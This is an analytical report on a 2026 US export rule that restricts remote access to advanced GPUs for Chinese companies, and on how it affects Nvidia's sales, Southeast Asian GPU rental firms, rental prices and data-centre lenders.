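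The rule also makes two changes that matter less here. It tightens the checks that foreign chip factories must make on designers from restricted countries, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, ending the confusion over sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### What happens to services that were already running?

Data centres that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence after that will "face future export restrictions".

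That is a strange penalty for a legal violation, and it resembles Nvidia's threat to withhold chips. BIS may have chosen it because its authority covers exports and transfers, and an operator that keeps serving an old customer with old chips is doing neither. Like Nvidia's threat, the penalty is weaker against an operator that has all the GPUs it wants. But few GPU rental firms can do without new American chips forever, and BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, the US blacklist for exports.

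The grace period does not cover new business. A data centre that first exceeds the threshold after 19 November needs a licence immediately, as does anyone selling new chips to a data centre that already exceeds it. Qualifying shipments already in transit had 30 days to arrive. Until 17 February, the rule does not require any operator to end a Chinese lease that was already running when the rule took effect. An operator that ended such a lease in November or December acted early, perhaps because it could not get more chips or did not expect to receive a licence.

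The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Because this is an "interim final" rule, it applies in the meantime, and BIS can revise it afterwards. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites key issues for companies to raise. The comment period closes four weeks before the deadline for existing services, so operators may have to apply for licences before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the method.

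### Was renting chips to Chinese companies already illegal?

The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and its press release describes remote computing as a way companies could circumvent restrictions already in force.

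BIS's past guidance makes it hard to argue that ordinary rentals broke the law. In January 2009 the bureau issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley therefore concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not previously stop data centres from selling remote access to customers in countries that could not receive the chips themselves without a licence. The new rule narrows that position considerably but does not abandon it entirely, because BIS still formally regulates the supply of the chip and looks at the cloud service only to decide whether that supply needs a licence.

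BIS could reply that the chips in some rental deals already needed a licence, because the older requirement, as the rule describes it, covers chips exported "for" companies with headquarters in China. If a rental firm bought thousands of GPUs to one Chinese company's order and put them in a building that nobody else used, the export was arguably for that company, regardless of who owned the servers. This argument is plausible for some of the largest leases but much weaker for a cloud company that rents the same GPUs to many customers.

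The dispute matters before 17 February because an operator that applies for a licence has to tell BIS what it has been providing and to whom. The operator risks only a refusal if its past service was legal, but the application could become evidence against it if BIS thinks otherwise. Some operators may therefore quietly drop their Chinese customers, even if they had a fair chance of getting a licence.

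### How the cap and the rule differ

The cap is a percentage and the rule's threshold is a fixed amount, so a firm can be under one and over the other. A firm that rents 4,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies is within the cap, at 40%, but those chips provide about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. A small firm that rents all of its 500 H100s to Chinese companies exceeds the cap, at 100%, but needs no licence under the data-centre control because it provides only 7.9 million TPP.

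| H100s rented to Chinese companies | Chinese share | Million TPP | 49% cap | Data-centre control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 40% | 63.3 | Within the cap | Licence needed |
| 500 of 500 | 100% | 7.9 | Over the cap | No licence needed |
| 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% | 126.7 | Over the cap | Licence needed |
| 700 of 2,000 | 35% | 11.1 | Within the cap | No licence needed |

(The table assumes that the cap covers the whole firm and counts GPUs, and that all of the firm's GPUs are in one data centre or in linked ones.)

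Without a licence, a firm can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies. Since 757 is 49% of about 1,545, a firm with fewer than 1,545 H100s reaches Nvidia's cap first, while a larger firm reaches the licensing threshold first. For B300s, the dividing line is only about 453 chips, or 57 servers. The leases that people in the industry talk about involve thousands of chips, so the licensing rule is much stricter than the cap for most of the business that matters.

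The rule is also harder to avoid than the cap. The cap spared existing contracts, while the rule covers existing services after 90 days. Nvidia can punish only its own customers, but the rule also applies to advanced chips from its competitor AMD. The rule can bind a data-centre owner that takes part in a transfer, whereas the cap could reach only indirectly, through tenants, an owner that just leases out space. The rule also takes into account who is behind a subsidiary or reseller, which the cap may not.

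The cap is stricter than the licensing rule in one respect, because BIS can license a Chinese lease of any size, while Nvidia has not described any way to apply for an exception. Nvidia could still refuse to sell more GPUs to an operator that had a licence to rent 80% of its GPUs to Chinese companies.

A third, similar-sounding limit appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on selling H200-class chips to China. This limit, also 50%, restricts how many chips sellers can ship to China, not the share of a foreign data centre's customers who are Chinese.

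Since 19 November, a rental firm that turns away a large Chinese customer may be doing so because of the cap, the rule or both. The cause would be fairly clear in two situations. If a firm stays well below 757 H100s or 222 B300s for Chinese customers but still cuts their share to 49%, it is probably following Nvidia's instruction. If a large firm has a Chinese share of 20% or 30% and cuts it further, the cap cannot be the reason, because the firm already met it.

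## What happened to chips and capacity meant for Chinese customers?

Within about ten days of the US rule taking effect, Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipments of new servers to much of Southeast Asia. Meanwhile, owners of chips meant for Chinese customers were trying to sell them or rent them to someone else. Most of the evidence comes from news reports published on 25 and 26 November, which give few exact dates for these events.

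### Nvidia stops shipments to four countries

On 26 November the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had told server manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The manufacturers told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to a Reuters summary of the report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would last only until Nvidia and its partners had worked out how to comply with the new rule.

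The rule almost certainly caused the halt. It requires licences for these four countries and Brazil, whereas Nvidia's cap applied everywhere and singled out no country. The halt may have had little effect beyond that of the rule itself, because a week is very little time to apply for and receive a licence, so a manufacturer that obeyed the rule would have had to stop most of these shipments anyway.

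Orders from American companies are the main exception, because the rule doesn't require licences for them in these four countries. If Nvidia also held back servers for American companies, it went further than the law required. The reports refer only to buyers "in" the four countries, which could include American companies with data centres there. Brazil may be absent only because few orders were going there.

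The halt is a poor measure of how many chips were on their way to serve Chinese companies, because it also stopped servers for buyers with no Chinese customers, and none of the accounts gives a number of servers.

Nvidia could probably sell the held servers elsewhere. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running the company during Jensen Huang's brief absence, said that Nvidia was still studying the controls but expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. Stan (2026) relays her remark from the American broadcaster CNBC in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but the long waits for new chips support her claim about demand.

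### Sellers refuse any Chinese rental

Also on 26 November, CNBC reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had told GPU rental firms they would not supply them if Chinese companies would be renting any of the capacity. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter and, according to Stan's summary, did not name any of the sellers.

The sellers' condition is much stricter than either the cap or the US rule. Suppose a firm orders 1,000 B300s for a new data centre. The sellers' condition would bar it from renting any of them to Chinese companies. If the cap applies to each new order, it would allow the firm to rent them 490. The US rule would allow 222 without a licence, and possibly all 1,000 with one.

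Accounts differ on which GPUs the condition covers. Stan writes that sellers will refuse to sell if any of "the resulting capacity" goes to Chinese companies, which means only the new chips. In Faisal's version, they refuse if the buyer rents any capacity to Chinese companies, which could include chips it has owned for years. A firm might already rent 8,000 GPUs to Chinese companies and 2,000 to others. If the condition covers only new chips, the firm can keep all its Chinese customers on the old ones. It could even move its other customers onto the new GPUs and, if it had a licence, offer the 2,000 freed GPUs to Chinese companies. If the condition covers all chips, the firm must end all 8,000 rentals before it can buy more. The narrower version is more likely, because Stan was reporting the CNBC story itself, while Faisal mentions it in passing.

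A seller may refuse business that the law allows because a flat refusal is simpler than making sure a sale stays just under the licensing threshold. To do that, the seller would have to find out how much computing power the data centre, and any linked data centres, already provide to Chinese companies, including through resellers. If it had reason to think that the total was too high and sold anyway, it would break the law. Refusing also costs the seller little while other buyers are waiting for the same chips. The recent criminal charges against a co-founder of Supermicro gave sellers another reason to be cautious.

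Nobody has reported that Nvidia ordered the refusal. The refusal makes Nvidia's 49% cap irrelevant for new chips bought from these sellers, since a firm that rents none of them to Chinese companies is well within the cap.

### Nvidia asks who the customers are

By the end of November Nvidia was also demanding customer lists from rental firms before it allocated any chips. It can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule, according to Faisal's summary of The Information's report. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

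With such a list, Nvidia could check both the cap and the licensing threshold. Suppose a firm plans to put 2,000 B300s in one data centre and rent 600 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The Chinese share is 30%, within the cap. But 600 B300s provide 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold, so whoever supplies the chips needs a licence. After reading the list, Nvidia could hardly argue that it did not know about the Chinese customer. But a customer list does not show a reseller's own customers.

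Faisal attributes the new requirements to export controls, but that explains only part of them. Taking chips back from a data centre that is behind schedule doesn't keep them from Chinese companies. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, probably the report that Faisal summarises, opens by describing how closely Huang watches the distribution of Nvidia's chips and the growing questions about a possible glut in 2027. The risk of a glut would give Nvidia another reason to want to know who the end customers are. A developer that needs 1,000 GPUs may ask three rental firms for a quote, and if all three then order chips, Nvidia sees demand for 3,000. With the customer lists, Nvidia could see that all three orders are for the same developer.

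Nvidia also has a financial reason to ask about customers, because it has promised to buy capacity from some rental firms under certain conditions. Kress told investors on 17 November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" in giving such support. It would probably have asked more questions even without the rule, though perhaps not so soon.

### Thousands of B300s go up for sale

On 25 November CNBC reported that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia GPUs, including thousands of B300s. Stan's account names only one of CNBC's three sources, Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware. Duhamel and one of the unnamed sources said the surge came directly from the US rule, and Duhamel added that one seller had given GPU Mart this reason. Both unnamed sources said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

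This is the most direct evidence that the rule, rather than the cap, led firms to offer chips for sale. But it includes only one seller's stated motive, reported secondhand, and a marketplace benefits from news of a sudden increase in supply. A firm might also have decided to sell after the cap but found a buyer's agent only after the rule.

The wording suggests that many of these B300s had never gone into service. A firm whose servers are already running can look for another customer to rent them over the internet. A firm that bought servers for one Chinese lease and still has them in crates may do better to sell them, especially if it has not yet paid for the space and power to run them.

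The "thousands" of chips on offer are few compared with the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. If sellers were offering 5,000 B300s, that would be 625 servers, worth well over $300 million at the US list price. Measured by TPP, each B300 equals about 3.4 H100s, so 5,000 would equal about 17,000 H100s. That is less than 2% of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress estimated Chinese companies rent abroad. Even 20,000 B300s would be about 7%.

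The grace period probably explains the small surplus, because operators already serving Chinese companies had no legal need to sell anything in November. But a firm that had ordered B300s for a Chinese customer and not yet started the service could lose that customer at once. More chips could come up for sale in February if BIS refuses many licences.

Second-hand buyers of these chips must still follow the US rule, but they can ignore Nvidia's cap and its demand for customer lists, at least until they want to buy from Nvidia directly. The chips' prices are several times higher in China than elsewhere, so some buyers may be tempted to smuggle them there.

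### Asian firms look for American customers

Rental firms across Asia had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US", according to Ronit Jain, chief executive of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for AI computing capacity. He was speaking to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in The Business Times as *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, adds that the firms were also looking for customers in Western Europe. The servers would stay in Asia, and the new customers would use them over the internet, as the Chinese customers had.

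Moving a GPU from a Chinese customer to an American one helps a firm meet both the cap and the rule, but the rule requires it to move many more. A firm that rents 8,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies would have to find other customers for 3,100 to meet the cap, but for 7,243 to continue without a licence if they are all in one data centre. Jain blamed the rule for the spare capacity, and these figures make that plausible. However, a firm that had started looking for other customers on 4 November because of the cap would have called the same American buyers.

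The search also supports the unnamed Singapore group's complaint about the cap, that non-Chinese customers are hard to find outside the United States. Three weeks after that complaint, according to Jain, Asian firms were turning to American and European customers.

It is harder to accept Jain's largest claim, quoted in The Business Times, that "all" the Asia-Pacific rental firms that sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity. A firm whose Chinese customer was still paying under an old lease had no spare capacity yet, and Reuters had described Chinese companies hurrying to rent more only a week before the rule. Jain may have included capacity that firms expect to lose in February or were building for Chinese customers who had not signed. He declined to name any sellers or buyers, and an exchange like his would earn money from these trades.

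Jain mentioned Taiwan as well as Singapore. Taiwan is not among the five countries to which chip shipments now need a licence, so the halt in shipments would not explain any spare capacity at firms there. The likely reason would be the part of the rule that limits services to Chinese companies, or else the sellers' refusal or Nvidia's cap.

An Asian firm may find it easier to replace a Chinese customer if it has many GPUs in one place. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs, wrote on X on 28 November that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. A developer cannot replace a tightly connected cluster by renting 500 GPUs from each of ten firms in four countries. If Musk is right, prices are falling for the kind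 of capacity that a small rental firm in Johor can offer. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent can use in Japan would be easier to rent to somebody else if they form one cluster.

Musk is the only operator quoted by name in these reports, and he competes with the Asian firms. SpaceX also has very large clusters to rent out, so it benefits if customers believe they are becoming scarce.

The accounts report that B300s were on offer and that Asian firms were approaching American customers, but none describes a finished deal or names a buyer, an agreed price or a new lease.

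### The price of a B300 hour

Liquid Compute, which says it tracks more than 200 data centre companies, publishes an index of the hourly price of renting one B300. The price fell by 7% in a little over three weeks, but on 24 November it was still 58% higher than a year earlier.

| Date | Price per B300-hour | One server of eight, rented all year |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $4.55 | about $319,000 |
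| End of October 2026 | $7.72 | about $541,000 |
| 24 November 2026 | $7.19 | about $504,000 |

(Faisal credits the $7.19 to CNBC and GPU Mart, which could make it look like a second, independent measurement. It is Liquid Compute's figure.)

At these prices, a year's rent on a server nearly equals its US list price, before deducting the cost of electricity, space and borrowing. The fall in price since October costs the owner about $37,000 over a year of constant use, less than the roughly $42,000 lost in one month without a customer. A firm that has lost a Chinese tenant is therefore better off accepting a 7% lower price if doing so fills the servers even a month sooner. This may be one way spare Asian capacity pushes the price down.

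It is hard to say how much of the fall came from the limits on Chinese customers. Of the two latest index readings, one came before both the cap and the rule and the other came after both, so the effects can't be separated. The fall may also have begun before either could have caused it. According to Bloomberg, Jain said the price had risen steadily for most of the year before "falling over the course of October". Some operators may have heard of the cap or the planned rule before the press reported them, but there is no evidence that this moved prices.

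A second measure has the advantage of covering several chips. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November:

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |

The B300 price here is about 50% higher than in Liquid Compute's index four days earlier, so the two sources must be measuring different things, perhaps different contract lengths or groups of providers. Only the direction of the price change is worth comparing, and the B300 became cheaper in both.

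The other three chips became more expensive. If Asian firms were losing Chinese customers on all their servers, those prices would probably have fallen, because Chinese companies also rent older chips, such as the B200s in Tencent's deal in Japan. The increase could be because most of the surplus was new B300s, as CNBC's sources described, while the older chips stayed under lease during the grace period. EconoTimes raises another possibility, that people expected the supply of B300s to improve. One week of prices is too little data to tell which explanation is right.

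Other capacity came onto the market in the same weeks, and much of it was unrelated to China. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary of 30 November, Parekh (2026) lists Anthropic returning chips and SpaceX cutting its rents alongside the chips that the China restrictions had freed. Parekh says SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per GPU-hour. Musk says that SpaceX's average price was rising. Both could be true if SpaceX cut prices for small deployments and raised them for large clusters.

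Smaller AI companies were adding to the supply as well. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some start-ups had committed to more servers than they could use and were quietly looking for others to take them. If large amounts of Asian capacity were reaching the American market, these brokers would have seen it too, so they may be describing a general surplus with several causes.

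A separate price for Asia would be the best test of whether the limits on Chinese customers lowered prices, but the published index figure is not divided by region. If B300s in Johor had become much cheaper than B300s in Texas since 16 November, the limits would be the obvious reason, because a San Francisco start-up renting out its extra servers has no particular effect on Johor. Jain expected prices to keep falling.

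### Why new chips were still scarce

On 25 November, while owners were offering B300s for immediate sale, the Taiwanese newspaper China Times reported that new orders for B300s would take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. According to Stan, the newspaper cited supply-chain sources. B300s ordered that day would arrive between late May and the beginning of September 2027. New orders for GB300s took 14 to 26 weeks. The delays affected only new orders.

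Rental prices can fall even while there is a long queue for new chips. Rents depend on how many GPUs are free this week, while the queue consists of companies that expect to need chips in the middle of next year and ordered them when rents were still rising. If rents kept falling, some of these companies would probably cancel, and the waits would get shorter. The reported waits also cover buyers worldwide, so they don't show whether Southeast Asia in particular had a surplus.

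With waits this long, a B300 server available immediately should be worth much more than one on order. At Liquid Compute's November price, a server in constant use brings in about $9,700 a week. Getting it 26 weeks sooner could bring in as much as $251,000 more in rent, and getting it 40 weeks sooner as much as $387,000, or roughly half to three-quarters of the server's price.

On these figures, the firms that bought B300s for Chinese customers should have been able to resell them quickly and without a loss, perhaps at a profit. If they sold for less than they paid, either buyers distrusted the chips' origin or the market was weaker than the waits suggest. The reports from late November do not include resale prices, which would show whether the firms took a loss.

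Even a firm that sells its chips at a profit gives up its place in the rental business. To replace them, it would have to wait for new chips, give Nvidia its customer list and, if the sellers keep to their condition, rent none of the new chips to Chinese companies.

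## Which data-centre owners and lenders depended on Chinese tenants?

Some of the largest data-centre owners in Southeast Asia relied heavily on Chinese tenants, above all ByteDance. A GPU rental firm that loses a Chinese customer can sell its servers or rent them over the internet to a customer elsewhere, but a data-centre owner can't move its building and usually owes a bank for the construction. By early December 2026, lenders had delayed or questioned at least six loans to data centres and GPU rental firms in Asia, worth up to $11.5 billion together. At least four of the six projects had Chinese customers.

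### Why losing a tenant hurts an owner more

Banks want to know who will pay the rent before they lend money for a data centre. A long lease with a large company gives the owner a steady income, so the owner can borrow much of the construction cost.

Suppose an owner borrows $700 million at 7% for a $1 billion data centre. It pays $49 million a year in interest and another $20 million for staff, maintenance and reserved power. A Chinese tenant pays $80 million a year in rent and a local company pays $30 million, which leaves the owner $41 million. If the Chinese tenant leaves and isn't replaced, the owner is $39 million short each year, before repaying any of the loan.

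A fee for ending the lease early may not cover the costs that continue after a major customer leaves, according to Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report. He listed reserved power, construction work and loan interest among these costs.

Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, quotes a former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project who said operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand, with half reserved for Chinese clients. They would have done this to fix the price, and thought the likely profit worth the risk of a penalty for unused power.

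Data-centre owners have some protection that rental firms lack. The US rule doesn't cancel leases, so a Chinese tenant that can no longer get chips may still owe rent, depending on its contract. A building also stays useful for much longer than a GPU. Asian banks have been slow to accept GPUs as collateral, according to the financial news service 9fin, and private credit funds, which charge more and take more risk, have done most of the region's lending against GPUs.

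An owner's rent also depends on what its tenant does with the servers. If a rental firm in Johor sells its B300s, the hall is left empty, and the owner needs a new tenant once the firm stops paying. If the firm instead rents the B300s to an American developer over the internet, the owner keeps its tenant and its rent. Owners therefore stood to benefit from the search for American and European customers that Stan described in late November, if it succeeded.

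### How much of the region's capacity is linked to China?

No public register shows who uses each data centre. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, counting only known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63%. In Malaysia and Thailand, more than 45% of capacity is linked to China.

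Assuming that both figures refer to the same total, about 31% of capacity has unknown tenants and about 37% has no known link to China. If the unknown tenants were Chinese as often as the known ones, about 46% of all capacity would have Chinese tenants. The true share could be lower, because American cloud companies also like to keep their locations private, or higher, because Chinese companies have had more reason to do so since 2022.

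The 32% figure is a better measure of how much owners depend on Chinese business in general than of how much space will become empty. Even if it were exact, it would not show how much capacity the US rule affects. A data centre full of ordinary servers for a Chinese online shop is linked to China but may contain no controlled chips. The rule also exempts recommender systems like TikTok's, and a Chinese-owned building may have some tenants from other countries.

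Mustaffa's former project manager gave a much gloomier forecast, saying that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. He gave no calculation, and his forecast was about planned capacity, which is easier to cancel than a running data centre.

Some owners outside these four countries also have Chinese tenants. Garcia Herrero writes that ByteDance's data centres in Finland could fall under the rule and that deals in Japan were already under review by 24 November, but does not name the companies in the Japanese deals. Only the data-centre control applies in Finland and Japan, so owners there are affected only if they house large Chinese rentals, such as Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan.

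### Bridge, DayOne and smaller owners

Two Singapore-based companies, Bridge Data Centres and DayOne, hold 35% of the combined capacity of Southeast Asia's ten largest owners, according to Garcia Herrero. Both are linked to China mainly through ByteDance.

DayOne was still borrowing easily a few weeks before the cap. In October 2026 it obtained another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) for its data centres in Johor, doubling a financing from the previous year, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). Seven lenders took part, according to *DayOne secures $3.67bn financing to support Malaysia's AI buildout* (Cheng, 2026). But by 26 November DayOne had paused its plan to list shares in the United States, according to *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary that calls the company ByteDance's biggest data-centre supplier.

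Bridge belongs to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm. Garcia Herrero writes that owners linked to China cannot use the rule's exemption for American buyers, but Bridge may qualify because the exemption also covers companies whose ultimate parent is American. The exemption would probably not help Bridge much, because it applies to chips that Bridge itself buys, while colocation tenants bring their own servers, and it doesn't remove the limit on services to Chinese companies.

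Bridge had also already lost Megaspeed, which used to buy capacity from it in Malaysia and denies diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bridge told lenders in a February 2026 memo that it had replaced Megaspeed with Zenlayer, a cloud provider, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026). This is the only case in these accounts where a named owner replaced a named tenant, and it happened months before the cap and the rule.

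Smaller owners may depend even more on a few Chinese companies. In September 2025, Zdata, a Chinese data-centre firm, sought about $500 million in private debt for a project in Johor, according to The Star's *Chinese data centre firm Zdata seeks US$500mil private loan* (2025). Its clients included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

Bankers had worried about this concentration before, and not only because of China. A senior banker told IFR, a financial publication, that different data centres tend to have the same large customers, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and ByteDance. A bank that lends to five owners may therefore be exposed to the same tenant through all five loans.

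### Who lent the money

Southeast Asian data centres have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, according to Garcia Herrero. In a syndicated loan, one or more banks arrange the deal and other lenders each take a part. She gives the shares of three groups of banks, which come to roughly these amounts:

| Lenders | Share | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asian banks | 31% | $14.9 billion |
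| European banks | 19% | $9.1 billion |
| Chinese banks | 12% | $5.8 billion |
| Others and unidentified | 38% | $18.2 billion |

Reuters reports the same $48 billion but credits it to Natixis, the French bank where Garcia Herrero is an economist, so it is not an independent estimate. Natixis is also one of the lenders now questioning a borrower in Indonesia.

Only $3.6 billion of the total went to projects that get more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese sources. Chinese and Southeast Asian banks were relatively exposed to these projects. Garcia Herrero warns that the figure is small because data are scarce. DayOne's loans in Johor, at 30 billion ringgit (about $7.3 billion), are twice the figure for the whole region. Either DayOne gets no more than 80% of its revenue from Chinese customers, or the figure omits its loans because data are missing. In both cases, lenders could lose far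 more than $3.6 billion if Chinese tenants left.

Chinese banks also lend to the tenants. Garcia Herrero writes that fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion, 64% of the total, to a loan for ByteDance that was reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. But Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion* reports that ByteDance told lenders the money was for general corporate purposes, while Reuters's sources said it was mainly for AI and for projects outside China.

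This loan is much safer for the banks than a loan to an owner whose main tenant is ByteDance. The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* explains that ByteDance borrowed against its whole business, including the revenue of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin. If a data centre in Johor never gets its chips, ByteDance still owes the money and can still pay. Adding the $18.9 billion to the data-centre loans would therefore exaggerate what Chinese banks stand to lose from empty buildings. The loan also makes ByteDance a better tenant, since it has the cash to pay rent on space it can't fully use.

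### The loan for Aolani's chips

Aolani Cloud is a GPU rental firm in Singapore that does business with ByteDance. In autumn 2026 it began inviting banks to join a $480 million loan. The loan would pay for Nvidia GPUs in a Malaysian data centre, and ByteDance would use the GPUs remotely, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). DBS, Singapore's largest bank, was arranging the loan.

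If Aolani spent the whole sum on B300 servers at the US list price, it could buy about 900 servers containing some 7,000 GPUs. That would be about a fifth of the 36,000 chips it has reportedly agreed to provide to ByteDance, but more than 30 times what a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

The US government announced its rule on Monday 16 November, and the next day lenders across the region tried to work out how it affected loans they had made or were preparing. By Wednesday, work on the Aolani loan had stopped, and bankers at five lenders considering it had discussed withdrawing or not joining for fear of breaking the new restrictions. (US export law also forbids lenders from financing a shipment they know violates the rules.) A week later, banks were still reassessing the loan but had not cancelled it, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data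 Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026).

Aolani told The Business Times that it was working with regulators and lenders so that the project could go ahead "in full compliance with the new ruling". Aolani would probably need a licence under both of the rule's controls, because it is a Singaporean firm buying chips for Malaysia and its customer is Chinese.

The timing is good evidence that the rule stopped this loan. Nvidia's 49% cap had been public for almost two weeks, and the five lenders were still evaluating a loan to buy chips for ByteDance. They may have thought the deal was exempt from the cap as an existing agreement, or they may not have taken a spoken instruction very seriously. The Business Times says the rule caught many dealmakers off guard.

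Aolani has lost time, but as far as the reports show, it had not yet bought these GPUs. The owner of the Malaysian building may be worse off if it has set aside space and power for the GPUs.

### Other loans that lenders delayed

Bloomberg reported on 25 November that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, according to Faisal. Three of them, for Bridge, Aolani and a Malaysian data-centre owner called Digital Halo, add up to about $7.5 billion. The fourth is probably the $300 million loan for a Thai data centre that CFi.CN mentions, from which a private credit fund withdrew. Reuters added two more in early December:

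| Borrower | Site | Known Chinese customer | Loan | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Malaysia | ByteDance | Up to $6.6 billion | Some held off to make more checks |
| Digital Halo | Malaysia | Alibaba | $372 million | One bank declined to join |
| Aolani | Malaysia | ByteDance | $480 million | Stopped work, then reassessed |
| Unnamed | Thailand | Not reported | $300 million | One fund withdrew |
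| Zankore | Indonesia | Not reported | Up to $3.1 billion | Stopped bringing in more lenders |
| PaleBlueDot | South Korea | Xiaohongshu | About $600 million | Asked whether it needs a licence |

One large loan to Bridge, which was still under negotiation, makes up about 85% of the billions that Bloomberg reported as frozen. Citigroup and JPMorgan had added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for following US export controls. If Bridge breaks them, the banks could declare a default, which normally allows a lender to demand early repayment. An owner with such a clause has to find out much more about what its tenants are doing.

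Dina's sources say the banks added this clause before the news of Jensen Huang's ties to Megaspeed's founder, which was out by 12 November. The clause therefore came before the rule, although Faisal describes it alongside the delays that followed the rule. The banks had reason to be careful with firms connected to Megaspeed. Campbell reports in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks* that JPMorgan and Citi both took part in a $2.8 billion loan in 2025 to a data-centre operator that did business with Megaspeed.

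On 18 November, about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said that their firms had not changed their loan terms. A week later, Standard Chartered, Citigroup and Singapore's big banks were reviewing their data-centre clients. The rule is the most likely reason for the change.

Zankore may not have any Chinese customers. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison is developing this GPU rental platform with Nokia and Nvidia. Zankore signed its loan in September but has not drawn any of the money. Lenders are now asking whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and what happens if the US delays, refuses or withdraws a licence. Zankore's trouble comes at least partly from the five-country control, under which it would need a licence even if all its customers were Indonesian.

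PaleBlueDot is an American company and its site is in South Korea, so it does not need a licence just to send chips there. But the site is for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, so PaleBlueDot needs a licence if it provides more than the permitted computing power.

On 1 December Yicai Global reported that a company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients had recently tried to extend its existing loans. The lenders delayed the process, saying they needed to make more checks. Yicai Global does not name the company or the lenders, or give the amount, so the company could be one of the borrowers in the table.

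If the report is right, this operator's position is more urgent than Aolani's, because a firm that can't extend a loan has to repay it on the due date, while one that can't get a new loan can postpone its project. Loans to build data centres can be short. The $6 billion loan Bridge was seeking for Thailand in March was likely to run for only 12 months, according to w.media's *Bridge Data Centres seeks up to US$6 billion loan for Thailand expansion* (2026). An owner with such a loan expects to replace it with a longer one when the building is finished and the tenants are paying. A delay of a few months could leave the owner unable to repay, even if no tenant has left.

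Faisal said Singapore loan bankers expected GPU financing in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months. Purush said lenders may now require a US licence before a borrower can draw money to buy chips. Two Reuters sources said banks may cancel signed but undrawn loans to rental firms that fail to get a licence.

Still, none of these accounts reports that a lender has cancelled a loan or demanded early repayment, and bankers told Reuters they were not withdrawing from the business. Borrowers in Asia-Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the figure does not show whether the boom continued afterwards.

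None of the reports gives Nvidia's cap as a lender's reason for a delay.

### Which owners could find American tenants?

American cloud companies are the obvious replacements for Chinese tenants, because they need a lot of space and can bring Nvidia chips into Southeast Asia without a licence if they don't use them to serve Chinese companies. Nvidia's halt on server shipments may have delayed them too, and there may not be enough of them. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports an estimate by Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, that about 36% of the large US cloud companies' overseas capacity could move to the United States if President Trump restricted American companies from building data centres abroad, as he announced in November. That would affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity.

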